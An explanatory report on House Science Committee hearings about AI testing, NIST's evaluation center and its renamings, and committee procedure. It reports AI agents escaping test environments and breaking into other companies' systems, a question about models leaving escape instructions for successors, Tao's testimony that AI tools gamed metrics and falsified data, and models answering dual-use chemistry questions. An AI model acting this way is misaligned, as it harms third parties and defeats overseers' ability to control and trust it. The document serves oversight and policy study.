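# Congressional Hearings on AI Standards and the Role of Federal Science Agencies in AI Evaluation

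## Background on AI evaluation, standards and the agencies involved

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee) writes legislation for most of the U.S. government's civilian research agencies and oversees how they carry it out. One of them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a small center that tests artificial intelligence. Others fund AI research or run the supercomputers it needs. The committee is therefore a natural place for members of Congress to question witnesses about what the government can learn about an AI system and how far to trust the findings. Following their testimony requires some familiarity with how people test AI and what each agency does.

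### How a test of AI works

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it fails or how well its safeguards hold, with a result that others can interpret. Suppose a tester gives a model 40 hacking exercises. In each one, the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden string of text. The tester decides beforehand on the time limit and which tools the model may use. If the model retrieves 22 strings, it scores 55%. Anyone with the same exercises and rules can repeat the test or run it on a newer model.

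An example from October 2026 is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked on with NIST's center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected the questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use" because a procedure for making a useful material may also serve to make a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) on the questions. The models generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%.

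Scale also looked at the models' safeguards. Models often identified a question as having a possible harmful use but in most cases answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not.

DualChem is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that different models get comparable scores. A measurement in the strict sense, which gives a value for a defined quantity by a known method and with a stated uncertainty, is harder to obtain. The 67% figure shows how often a model answers these questions correctly. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is, because the relevant quantity is "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. A model that does well on the questions might still be of little use to a novice without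 a laboratory, while one that does badly overall might supply the one step the novice was missing.

Benchmarks also become less informative as they circulate. Max Fenkell, who heads policy at Scale, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, meaning they get better at the familiar questions without a matching gain in general ability. Scale therefore kept the DualChem data away from the models. Statistical analysis is another weakness. NIST has argued in a report, AI 800-3, that evaluations of language models are more valid when evaluators explicitly state the statistical model behind their analysis. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a three-point gap between two models reflects more than chance.

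A voluntary standard is an agreed technical specification or practice that no law requires anyone to follow, unless a rule or contract adopts it. A standard for a chemistry test might specify how to choose the questions, how often to repeat each one and what to report. NIST is developing similar guidance for evaluating uplift. In November 2026 it requested public comment on draft practices, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by February 22, 2027. The draft isn't a standard because it comes from one agency and not from agreement among many parties. Developers are still free to follow or ignore it, as they would be with a voluntary standard.

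A regulation is a binding rule, usually backed by a penalty. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a useful comparison with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyzes and publishes the data, and sets mandatory national safety standards. With AI, the federal government has mostly only run evaluations, and even those have required the companies' consent. Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the center at NIST and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

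The line between voluntary and binding is less firm than these definitions suggest, because the government also buys AI, and a company that wants to sell to it may find an optional test hard to decline. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. Developers can satisfy the neutrality requirement by releasing certain information, including their evaluations, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee hearing charter (a staff memo on a hearing's purpose and background). NIST reports that its center has also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI.

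### What the Science Committee covers

Under House rules, the Science Committee handles NIST, the National Science Foundation, scientific research and development, energy research, and the nonmilitary energy laboratories. It also oversees the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The committee's responsibilities include the standardization of weights and measures, the older NIST work from which AI testing has grown.

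Other committees handle several issues that are important for AI. The Energy and Commerce Committee covers consumer protection and interstate commerce, so a bill to fine a company for misleading people about its chatbot would normally go there. A separate House committee oversees the intelligence agencies. The Science Committee can authorize a program, which creates it and sets a ceiling on its funding, but the Appropriations Committee writes the bills that provide the money.

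This explains why the committee deals with testing and standards and does not regulate AI companies. It can tell NIST to develop a test, but a law requiring developers to run that test before selling a model would fall largely to Energy and Commerce. A bill can go to more than one committee, and ambitious ones often do. The arrangement is a little awkward because the members whose job includes hearing how good AI tests are cannot, on their own, attach legal consequences to the results.

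The first question in the charter for a January 2026 hearing on the White House's AI Action Plan, a strategy from July 2025, was which of the plan's main recommendations fell within the committee's jurisdiction. Many of the recommendations on testing did. The plan recommended that NIST, its center, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department build a national "ecosystem" for AI evaluations, and the committee has some jurisdiction over all four. But the plan also gave the center the lead in evaluating national security risks from frontier models, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and suggested that it work with the national security agencies, most of which other committees oversee.

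### The agencies and the 2020 Act

NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It develops guidance and frameworks for AI but has no power to regulate AI companies. A center within NIST tests the most advanced American and foreign models.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research and education, mostly at universities. Since 2024 it has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power and data they could not easily afford.

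The Energy Department's Office of Science funds AI research, and according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, some of that work is classified. The department also oversees the national laboratories and operates three of the world's fastest supercomputers: Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates the other agencies' research. It led the work on the AI Action Plan, and its director, Michael Kratsios, was the only witness at the January hearing.

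Congress gave these agencies their AI duties in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Science Committee led the bill, which became law in January 2021 as part of that year's defense authorization act. Congress put the White House science office in charge of coordinating a national AI initiative. It directed NSF to fund AI research and education and to set up a task force to study whether a shared national research resource was feasible. NIST's main assignment was to write the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help organizations manage the risks of their AI systems. The January 2026 hearing was partly preparation for renewing the Act.

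The Act also contains the federal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment in pursuit of objectives set by people (U.S. Code, available in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*). The definition is broad enough to include both spam filters and frontier models.

The Act does not mention NIST's testing center, which came almost three years later. One Commerce Secretary created the center and another reshaped it, which partly explains why it has had three names in three years.

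### The center's three names and its mission

The center began in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The institute tried to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them, according to a summary from the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that PubKGroup reposted in *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*.

The Trump administration first considered keeping "safety" in the institute's name. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that used that name and left the office with largely the same responsibilities. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at an awards ceremony that people wanted a place to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?" He added, "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards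 and Innovation*).

In June 2025 Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The department made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing and gave it six duties:

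- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
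- look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
- coordinate with other agencies, among them the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, on methods and on the evaluations themselves;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

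The six duties do not include the word "safety". The general task of defining AI's risks has narrowed to "demonstrable risks", for which the department's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Half of the duties concern foreign systems or foreign governments, an emphasis missing from the Nextgov/FCW description of the old institute. But the center stayed inside NIST, and it still tested models, wrote guidance and worked by voluntary agreement.

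MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. That seems right about the kind of work the center does, but it seems to overstate how much of the subject matter stayed the same. The center's six duties do not obviously cover models that give bad medical advice or discriminate against job applicants. When committee staff summarized the duties for members in January 2026, they left out the task of resisting foreign regulation.

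The third name came on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. The order's term includes spam filters, because it covers everything that the 2020 Act defines as AI, regardless of capability, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

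By the next day NIST had retitled its general page on AI, online since 2017, *Super intelligence*. NSF's *Super Intelligence* now describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". The testing center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which adds one letter to the old abbreviation. The exact day of that change is uncertain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12, and FedScoop called the center "recently renamed" later that month. The center was therefore probably renamed in the two weeks after the order, and the wording of the new name suggests that the order was almost certainly the reason.

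The mission hardly changed this time. The current version, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six duties in the same order, with "SI" replacing "AI" throughout. The only other notable change is that the center now works on standards with "NIST staff", where the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. It is unclear whether that edit is significant.

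The order did not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, so the law still uses the term "artificial intelligence" while the agencies use "super intelligence." *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition of the new term. Wiley Rein expects the proposals to affect the 2020 Act and the laws that authorize AI work at NIST, NSF and the Energy Department. Only Congress can amend those laws, and in the House most of that work would start in the Science Committee.

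## How the Science Committee takes testimony

The Science Committee usually takes testimony before it amends a law like the 2020 Act. Members question witnesses in public and build a record that staff can use when drafting a bill. Nobody votes on legislation at a hearing, and a witness's answers do not legally bind an agency.

The January 14, 2026, hearing on the AI Action Plan is useful to follow from start to finish because several members asked about NIST and its testing center, then called CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was the only witness before the Research and Technology Subcommittee, which handles NIST, the National Science Foundation and technical standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Haley Stevens of Michigan is its ranking member, the most senior Democrat. Brian Babin of Texas chairs the full committee, and Zoe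 Lofgren of California is its ranking member.

### Calling the hearing

The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing. The House Science Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* require the chair to announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead. The chair can give less notice only with the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. A subcommittee chair like Obernolte also needs the full committee chair to agree to the date. Two members are enough to take testimony, so the minority cannot block a hearing by staying away.

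The minority cannot force a committee meeting on its own. Any three members of a House committee can ask in writing for a special meeting on a particular subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). But if the chair does not schedule it, only a majority of the committee can require it, so the minority would need votes from the other party.

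Staff then publish the charter, although the committee's rules do not require one. The January charter listed five questions, one about the committee's jurisdiction and the others about what might get in the way of carrying out the plan, how Congress could help, what further legislation would complement the plan, and how Kratsios's office was coordinating the agencies.

All five questions take the plan as given, and none is about whether the center has the people or the methods for the testing that the plan assigns to it. This may be because the charter is partly a briefing and partly a case for the committee's own bills. In the charter's background pages, staff of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee went through the plan's recommendations and noted at least five bills the committee had already passed that would do similar things, including one to authorize a center for evaluating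 AI systems.

### Choosing witnesses and collecting their statements

The majority normally invites the witnesses, including some the minority wants, after the two sides negotiate. If the majority refuses, the minority can use the "minority witness rule," which Congress created in 1970. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) explains that a majority of the minority members must ask the chair before the hearing ends, and that in recent cases they have done so by letter. They may then call their own witnesses on at least one day.

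The minority's right to call witnesses is modest. The chair still picks the date, decides whether the witnesses appear together or one at a time, and can exclude testimony that strays from the announced subject. The committee does not have to subpoena a minority witness who declines to come. Members rarely invoke the rule, and it works mainly as a threat that encourages the majority to negotiate. The Congressional Research Service's examples are from other committees, in 2004, 2005 and 2017.

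Kratsios was the only witness in January, so no one else testified about NIST. A former employee of the center, for example, might have described what it could and could not test. Democrats had to supply the evidence against his account themselves. Stevens said in her opening statement that the fiscal 2026 budget cut NIST by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory programs.

Witnesses are supposed to file a written statement and a curriculum vitae 48 hours before they appear. Those from outside government must also disclose:

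- any federal grants or contracts related to the subject of the hearing that they, or an organization they represent, received in the past 36 months, with the amounts;
- any related payments or contracts from foreign governments over the same period, with the amount and the country;
- whether they serve as a director, officer, adviser or similar for an organization with an interest in the subject.

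The committee should post these statements online a day before the witness appears, and must do so no later than a day afterward.

The disclosure does not cover money from American companies, which is a gap when the testimony is about AI testing. A professor whose laboratory depends on a gift from an AI developer would not have to mention the gift unless the professor also advised the company or held a similar position there. Members can ask about such gifts, but they have to think to do so. Some House committees can exclude a witness who files late, but the Science Committee's rules set no penalty and require filing 48 hours in advance only "insofar as is practicable".

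### Five minutes at a time

*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), published on the website Tech Policy Press, is a lightly edited text of the whole January hearing. The hearing began with statements of about five minutes each from Obernolte, Stevens, Babin and Lofgren. Kratsios then had five minutes to summarize his testimony before questions started.

Under the committee's rules, members of the two parties take turns, and each gets five minutes, including the witness's answers. No member gets a second turn until everyone present has had one. Eleven Republicans and eleven Democrats questioned Kratsios, so the questioning could run for nearly two hours without any member spending more than five minutes on a subject. Obernolte closed the hearing after one round.

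The format rewards members who make speeches and witnesses who give long answers. Lofgren asked five questions in a row about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that had been producing sexual images of people without their consent. Kratsios replied that he was not involved in the government's purchase of Grok and cited a White House memo on how agencies should use AI. He did not answer her question about whether he had briefed the president.

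The rules also allow longer questioning. On a motion, the chair can give selected members or committee staff up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties, to question one witness. This would probably suit a technical subject such as the validity of an AI test much better, because a staff expert could ask follow-up questions. The subcommittee did not use this method in January.

Members did not work through the charter's list in order, but their questions about NIST and the center correspond to it fairly well.

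| Charter question, in brief | What members asked | What Kratsios answered | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which recommendations matter most to this committee? | Babin asked how changes to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would keep government guidance neutral. | NIST should concentrate on measurement science and stay out of politics. | What the new framework would contain |
| What could get in the way? | Suhas Subramanyam (D-VA) asked why the government was recruiting technologists after firing more than 400 people at NIST. | These were separate issues, and agencies should have the staff that their goals require. | Why NIST needed to lose those people |
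| How can Congress help? | Obernolte asked whether Congress should write the center into law. | The center was important and should focus on standards. | Yes or no |
| What other legislation would help? | Sarah McBride (D-DE) asked about standard evaluation documents for AI models. Bill Foster (D-IL) wanted NIST to bring companies together on standards for communication between AI agents. | The documents were worth considering. His team had just been discussing agent standards. | Whether the administration supported McBride's bill |
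| How is the White House coordinating the agencies? | Stevens asked for a commitment to NIST's manufacturing programs. Valerie Foushee (D-NC) asked why Commerce had canceled a $285 million semiconductor institute. | He would talk to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. | Any commitment, and the reason for the cancellation |

Obernolte's question about the center was the friendliest of these and arguably the most important. He said that two administrations in a row had set up a testing body at NIST, and that it was unhealthy for each new administration to build its own when the work needed continuity. He asked whether Congress should make the center permanent. Kratsios described what the center ought to do but did not say whether it should be established in law, and Obernolte thanked him and moved on.

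In reply to McBride, who compared her proposed documents to nutrition labels, Kratsios said there was an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models. He argued that most companies will use smaller models adapted to a particular job in finance, health or farming and trained on data the frontier models lacked. He therefore thought NIST could do the most good by working out how to measure models in general, so that a hospital or a bank could evaluate its own.

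That is a reasonable view of where most AI use will be, and it fits NIST's traditional work. It fits less well with the plan Kratsios had come to defend, which gives the center the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Obernolte had opened the hearing by praising the center for that kind of work, a report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A small center has to choose between the two jobs, though a large agency could do both. McBride had little time left to pursue the point, and no later member returned to it.

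Kratsios told members he was not familiar with five subjects or their details: the NIST firings, a Labor Department research hub, the canceled semiconductor institute, federal guidance on "truthful" AI output, and the purchases of Grok. He does not run any of the agencies involved, but coordinating agencies is a large part of his office's work, and the charter had given him notice of a question about it.

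No member asked how the center chooses which models to test, how many people it has to test them, or how much confidence to place in its results.

### What different witnesses can say

Federal officials usually testify voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Testimony by Executive Branch Officials* (2019) attributes this mostly to incentives, since Congress controls agencies' money and can rewrite their duties. In its example from the early 1980s, a White House policy director refused to appear before a House appropriations subcommittee, and the Appropriations Committee cut the budget of the director's office to zero. After negotiations with the Senate, the office got $2.5 million of the $2.9 million it had requested. The Science Committee does not write spending bills, so it cannot make that threat by itself.

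Advisers to the president sometimes refuse to testify, arguing that they must be able to give private advice. Kratsios would find that argument awkward to make because the Senate confirmed him in March 2025, and senators commonly ask nominees to promise to answer future requests from Congress.

Officials who agree to testify are still limited in what they can say. The White House budget office reviews agencies' testimony before budget hearings, and agencies also need its clearance for what they tell Congress about pending legislation. In a 2017 memo, the office's director said the aim was an administration that "speaks with one voice". An official who personally likes a bill therefore can't endorse it for the administration until the White House has taken a position. This may explain why Kratsios would not say whether Congress should write the center into law, although he may have been undecided.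 The same process would apply to a NIST scientist with a strong opinion on a bill about AI testing.

Officials are also more likely to refuse questions about intelligence, ongoing law enforcement and discussions within the executive branch. Intelligence matters for AI evaluation because some of the most important tests concern weapons and hacking. The committee can close a hearing to the public by a recorded vote, with a majority of members present, if open testimony would endanger national security. It can extend a closed hearing by one day, while the House committees on intelligence, armed services, homeland security and appropriations can add up to five consecutive days.

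A professor, company executive or nonprofit researcher does not need White House clearance and can tell the committee that a bill is a mistake. An executive, however, will be careful about saying anything that might help a competitor or a plaintiff, and an outside evaluator may have promised a developer confidentiality. Witnesses can bring a lawyer to advise them on their constitutional rights, but they cannot count on ordinary legal privileges such as attorney-client privilege. The committee's rules let the chair decide whether to recognize those privileges, and members can appeal the decision to the full committee.

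Since 2025, House rules have also let nongovernmental witnesses testify remotely if the majority leader approves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. That could help a small research group without an office in Washington.

### After the hearing

Members have ten days after a hearing to send the witness further questions in writing. For Kratsios, that period ran to January 24. The questions and any answers go into the record, and witnesses can often use their answers to address technical matters properly. But the committee's rules set no deadline for the answers and do not say what happens if none arrive. The rules also provide no way to hold witnesses to promises they make during a hearing. Kratsios offered to follow up with several members, including Foushee on the canceled institute and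 Foster on agent standards.

Outside groups can also get material into the record, although the committee's rules give them no right to file. They usually go through a member, who has the same ten days to submit "brief and pertinent" material. The committee decides what is pertinent. An organization with evidence about a flawed benchmark, for example, would send it to a member's office and ask that member to submit it.

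A member can also submit a document during the hearing by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection would block. Lofgren did this with a letter in which 36 state attorneys general opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. Obernolte allowed it without objection, even though he favors some federal limits on the states.

Under the rules, the committee prints hearing transcripts only "when it is decided they will be printed". A printed transcript must be nearly word for word. Speakers can correct transcription errors, but if they ask to change what they said, the committee puts the request in an appendix and marks the place with a footnote.

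Until then, readers depend on the video and on unofficial transcripts, which can contain errors. In the Tech Policy Press transcript, Kratsios says that NIST is well placed to set standards around "Tuscan eval", almost certainly a mishearing of "test and eval". The transcript also attributes to Obernolte an answer that clearly belongs to Kratsios. Tech Policy Press asks readers to check the official audio before quoting.

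### The request to the Government Accountability Office

Much of the January hearing was about whether federal law should override state AI laws, rather than about testing. Lofgren, Luz Rivas and Don Beyer attacked President Trump's order against state AI laws, and Obernolte argued for separate federal and state "lanes", but they had no common list of the laws they were arguing about.

In a letter of February 18, 2026, published by the House Science Committee, the two Republican chairs, Babin and Obernolte, asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to study federal and state laws and regulations on AI. They also asked it to examine more general laws that could apply to AI, which would presumably include consumer protection statutes that never mention it.

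The idea came partly from the bipartisan House AI task force that Obernolte had co-led, which recommended a similar study in December 2024. The letter also quotes a 2020 memo in which the White House budget office told agencies to check whether existing rules are adequate before writing new ones. A study suits the subject better than a hearing because a witness could not cover the laws of 50 states in five minutes of testimony. Babin and Obernolte limited the study to law and did not ask the auditors to examine the center or the quality of the government's AI tests. Lofgren and Stevens received copies of the letter but did not sign it.

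### What the minority cannot do

The chair approves every investigation in the committee's name and issues its subpoenas. The rules require the chair to notify the ranking member before issuing a subpoena and, where practicable, to consult that member a day ahead, but the chair does not need the member's consent. Democrats receive about a third of the committee's budget, which pays for their own staff, but their investigations rely on information people provide voluntarily. In January, Lofgren wrote to Kratsios that she was starting an investigation into Grok, but she could not compel him to respond. She had shown the letter to Babin and invited Republicans to sign it.

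In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. On August 10, Casar, Ramirez and 17 other House Democrats (2026) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to ask for immediate open hearings, where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would speak about the dangers. Foushee was the only signatory who had questioned Kratsios in January.

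A committee chair with jurisdiction over the subject could have called the hearing, and Babin would have had a good claim to one on how the tests failed. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) therefore slightly overstates Johnson's control when it reports that only he could make the hearing happen. But the chairs all belong to Johnson's party, so Democrats still needed a Republican to agree. It is unclear whether any such hearing took place.

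The members also wrote to the companies directly. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that 29 lawmakers, led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California, sent the letter to OpenAI. One of the letter's 23 questions was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Both companies replied, but on September 2 Casar told OpenAI that its answer was "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs the members had asked for, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). A committee chair could have subpoenaed the logs, which would show what the agents did rather than the company's account of it.

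Lofgren has had less success with the government than Casar had with the companies. On October 16 she wrote to Lutnick that the Commerce Department had not produced any documents, communications or records in response to her requests, and had not formally replied to any of them in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). She sent a similar complaint to Energy Secretary Chris Wright and gave both departments until November 6 to respond. It is unclear whether Commerce met the deadline.

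Commerce is NIST's parent department, so its silence matters for oversight of AI testing. When Stevens and Foushee asked Kratsios about Commerce programs in January, he said he would raise the matter with Lutnick, but by Lofgren's account, Lutnick's department was not answering the committee's most senior Democrat.

On November 12 Lofgren sent letters telling more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026). The recipients include a rare-earths company and two climate scientists, so the letters go well beyond AI. In writing to the agencies, she cited the Federal Records Act, which already requires them to keep their records. She warned the private recipients that failing to comply might count as deliberate obstruction of Congress.

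The warning is bold, given that its sender cannot issue a subpoena. The letters make more sense as preparation for a future chair who is willing to issue one, since a subpoena is of little use if the records no longer exist.

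## What witnesses have told the committee about testing AI

The Science Committee has held at least eight hearings on AI since September 2022. At the first, members worried mostly about biased software for credit and housing. By July 2026 they were discussing an OpenAI model that had broken into another company's systems. The witnesses' disagreements have changed less than the technology, and they still differ over whether anyone can measure AI well enough to write standards for it, whether developers should have to accept tests, and whether the government needs its own testers.

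### Whether the science is ready

The Research and Technology Subcommittee, then chaired by Stevens, held its hearing on "trustworthy AI" on September 29, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The charter by staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2022) listed testing among the subjects, along with harmful bias and ways to make AI decisions easier to explain.

In the hearing printed as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), Randy Feenstra of Iowa, the senior Republican, said Congress first had to define what makes AI safe and trustworthy. His list included accuracy, privacy, reliability, transparency, fairness and accountability. A system can improve on one of these while getting worse on another, so a single standard for trustworthy AI would need some way of trading them off. Feenstra hoped the witnesses would help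 with that.

Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, gave an example of a measurement that looks sound but isn't. He said most states use automated risk scores somewhere in their criminal justice systems. Officials want the scores to predict whether a person will commit another crime, but the data include only arrests and convictions.

Suppose people in two neighborhoods commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol one of them twice as heavily. A model trained on arrests will rate that neighborhood's residents as riskier, and it will appear accurate when checked against later arrests. Police may respond by patrolling the neighborhood even more, which produces more arrests and makes the model look more accurate still. Testing the model on more people would not help, because the test measures arrests rather than crimes.

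Isbell wanted developers to open their data to inspection and to build systems that give a reason with each score. This advice suited the scoring systems of 2022 but is less helpful for current language models, which will write a plausible reason for almost any answer, whether or not it reflects how they produced that answer.

Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's program on trustworthy AI, told the committee there was "much more work to do" on ways to evaluate trustworthiness, especially for particular properties and uses. She also said NIST would publish its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as it did, and would update it as knowledge improved. NIST was therefore about to tell organizations to measure their AI risks before anyone had worked out how to measure many of them. This seems defensible for voluntary guidance, since a company can follow the parts that work and NIST can revise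 the rest, but such guidance would be a poor basis for a test that a product has to pass.

The full committee took up the subject on June 22, 2023, when general-purpose models had become the main concern. Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, recommended government research on several "moonshots", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One was a general way to evaluate the safety and security of AI systems before release. Another was a way to design an AI agent that keeps to a set of values in every situation. Matheny supported safety tests before release more clearly than anyone else on the panel, but by calling a general method for them a moonshot, he implied that it did not yet exist.

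He suggested prizes as a quick way to reach that goal. The government would pay only for results, and small companies would avoid the cost of applying for grants. Prizes would probably work better for narrow problems than for the moonshots. A judge can tell whether a team has made a model reveal a password, but would have trouble deciding whether a team had found a general test of safety.

Four months later, on October 18, Tabassi testified for NIST again at a joint hearing of two subcommittees (Tabassi, 2023, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that witnesses at what was almost certainly this hearing praised the government's early work but thought more was necessary. Within two weeks, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI and the Commerce Department announced the institute that became the center.

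The most pessimistic account of the science came from Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, at the most recent hearing, on December 1, 2026. *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao* (2026) begins with mathematics, where AI agents have solved many long-standing problems. Mathematics suits AI because people can check an answer quickly and reliably, but much of what people want from AI in other fields is subjective or depends on messy data. Tao said that AI tools had gamed the metrics that reward them, pushed mathematical models far outside the range where they are safe to use, and misread or even falsified data to reach a goal. Human scientists do these things too, but he warned that the checks that catch human fraud and error may be "grossly inadequate" for a highly capable model.

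Tao's problem is different from Isbell's. The risk score failed because people chose the wrong thing to count, but a capable model can get a good result even on a well-chosen test without doing the task properly. Evaluators now have to rule out both problems, and the second is harder because each new model may find a shortcut that the last one missed.

### The letter of December 2023

The committee's leaders had by then given an opinion on the science of AI safety. In late 2023, NIST was preparing to fund outside research through its new institute. On December 14, Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who then chaired the committee, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, with Lofgren and four subcommittee leaders from both parties. They asked how NIST would choose whom to fund. NIST had not announced a competition or explained how it would review proposals for scientific merit.

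The members also criticized the research itself. They wrote that its findings were often "self-referential", meaning that safety researchers relied on one another's work and did not revise it in response to criticism from outside experts. They noted that people in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. They wrote that NIST should hold this research to the same standards as other federally funded science.

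Politico reported that NIST was planning to work with RAND. Six months earlier, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had told the committee that the government should invest in AI safety research. This was not improper, and his advice may well have been right. But the committee's disclosure form covers only past grants and contracts, so he would not have had to report the planned work on it.

The letter shows fairly clearly that the committee defines scientific merit as open competition and review by experts outside the group that does the work. The members were surely right about competition, since the agency can announce a grant even in a new field. Outside review is harder to insist on because a young field has few qualified outsiders, and publishing every detail of a test for weapons knowledge would weaken the test.

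The standard also covers only procedure. A careful, peer-reviewed study of recidivism scores could meet it and still make the error Isbell described. To catch that error, reviewers would have to ask what a test measures and how well its result predicts harm outside the test, and the members did not ask NIST about either.

Their position on peer review has since come under pressure from the White House. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a proposed rule that would let political appointees choose which research proposals receive federal money, instead of peer reviewers. Thousands of scientists have objected. At a hearing in July 2026, Kratsios defended the change, arguing that fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas, and said that National Science Foundation awards would still depend on merit. If the rule takes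 effect and covers research on AI testing, the committee will find it awkward to hold evaluators to a standard that the rest of federal science no longer has to meet.

### Voluntary or required testing

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made the early case for voluntary standards in *Trustworthy AI House SST Testimony* (2022). He said his part of the Chamber advocated policies that promote growth and innovation. He praised NIST's framework because it was voluntary, applied across industries and was developed by consensus. He also argued that the United States was in a race with China that it had to win, and could win only if Americans trusted AI. In the Chamber's polling, 85% of Americans thought the United States should lead in AI.

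Tabassi's testimony at the same hearing supports a good argument for this approach. If the measures are immature, a law that requires them will lock in today's mistakes, while NIST can correct a voluntary guide without returning to Congress. Companies that helped write the guide may also be more willing to use it.

Crenshaw told members that a Chamber commission on AI would report early the next year. The commission reported in March 2023 and called for regulation based on risk.

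Matheny and Rumman Chowdhury gave the main reply in June 2023. Matheny agreed that the United States should lead in AI and argued that safety testing would help it do so. He said a serious AI accident could end the American lead, as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. In aviation and pharmaceuticals, by contrast, he said government involvement in standards and testing had made products safer, customers trusted them, and American companies led the market. Chowdhury, a Harvard researcher who had run Twitter's work on machine learning accountability, made the same point by saying that drivers are comfortable at high speed because their cars have brakes.

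These comparisons are persuasive that testing can build trust, but less persuasive about when to require it. Regulators can require a drug trial because they largely agree on what it should measure, such as how many patients recover. Matheny's call for research on evaluation suggests that there was much less agreement on what AI tests should measure.

Neither witness proposed that a developer should need a passing grade from the government before releasing a model. Matheny wanted to "ensure" that developers assess risks before training very large models and test the models before release, but his spoken statement did not explain how. He was more specific about reporting, proposing that companies be required to tell the government about very large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, such as those involving more than 10^26 operations.

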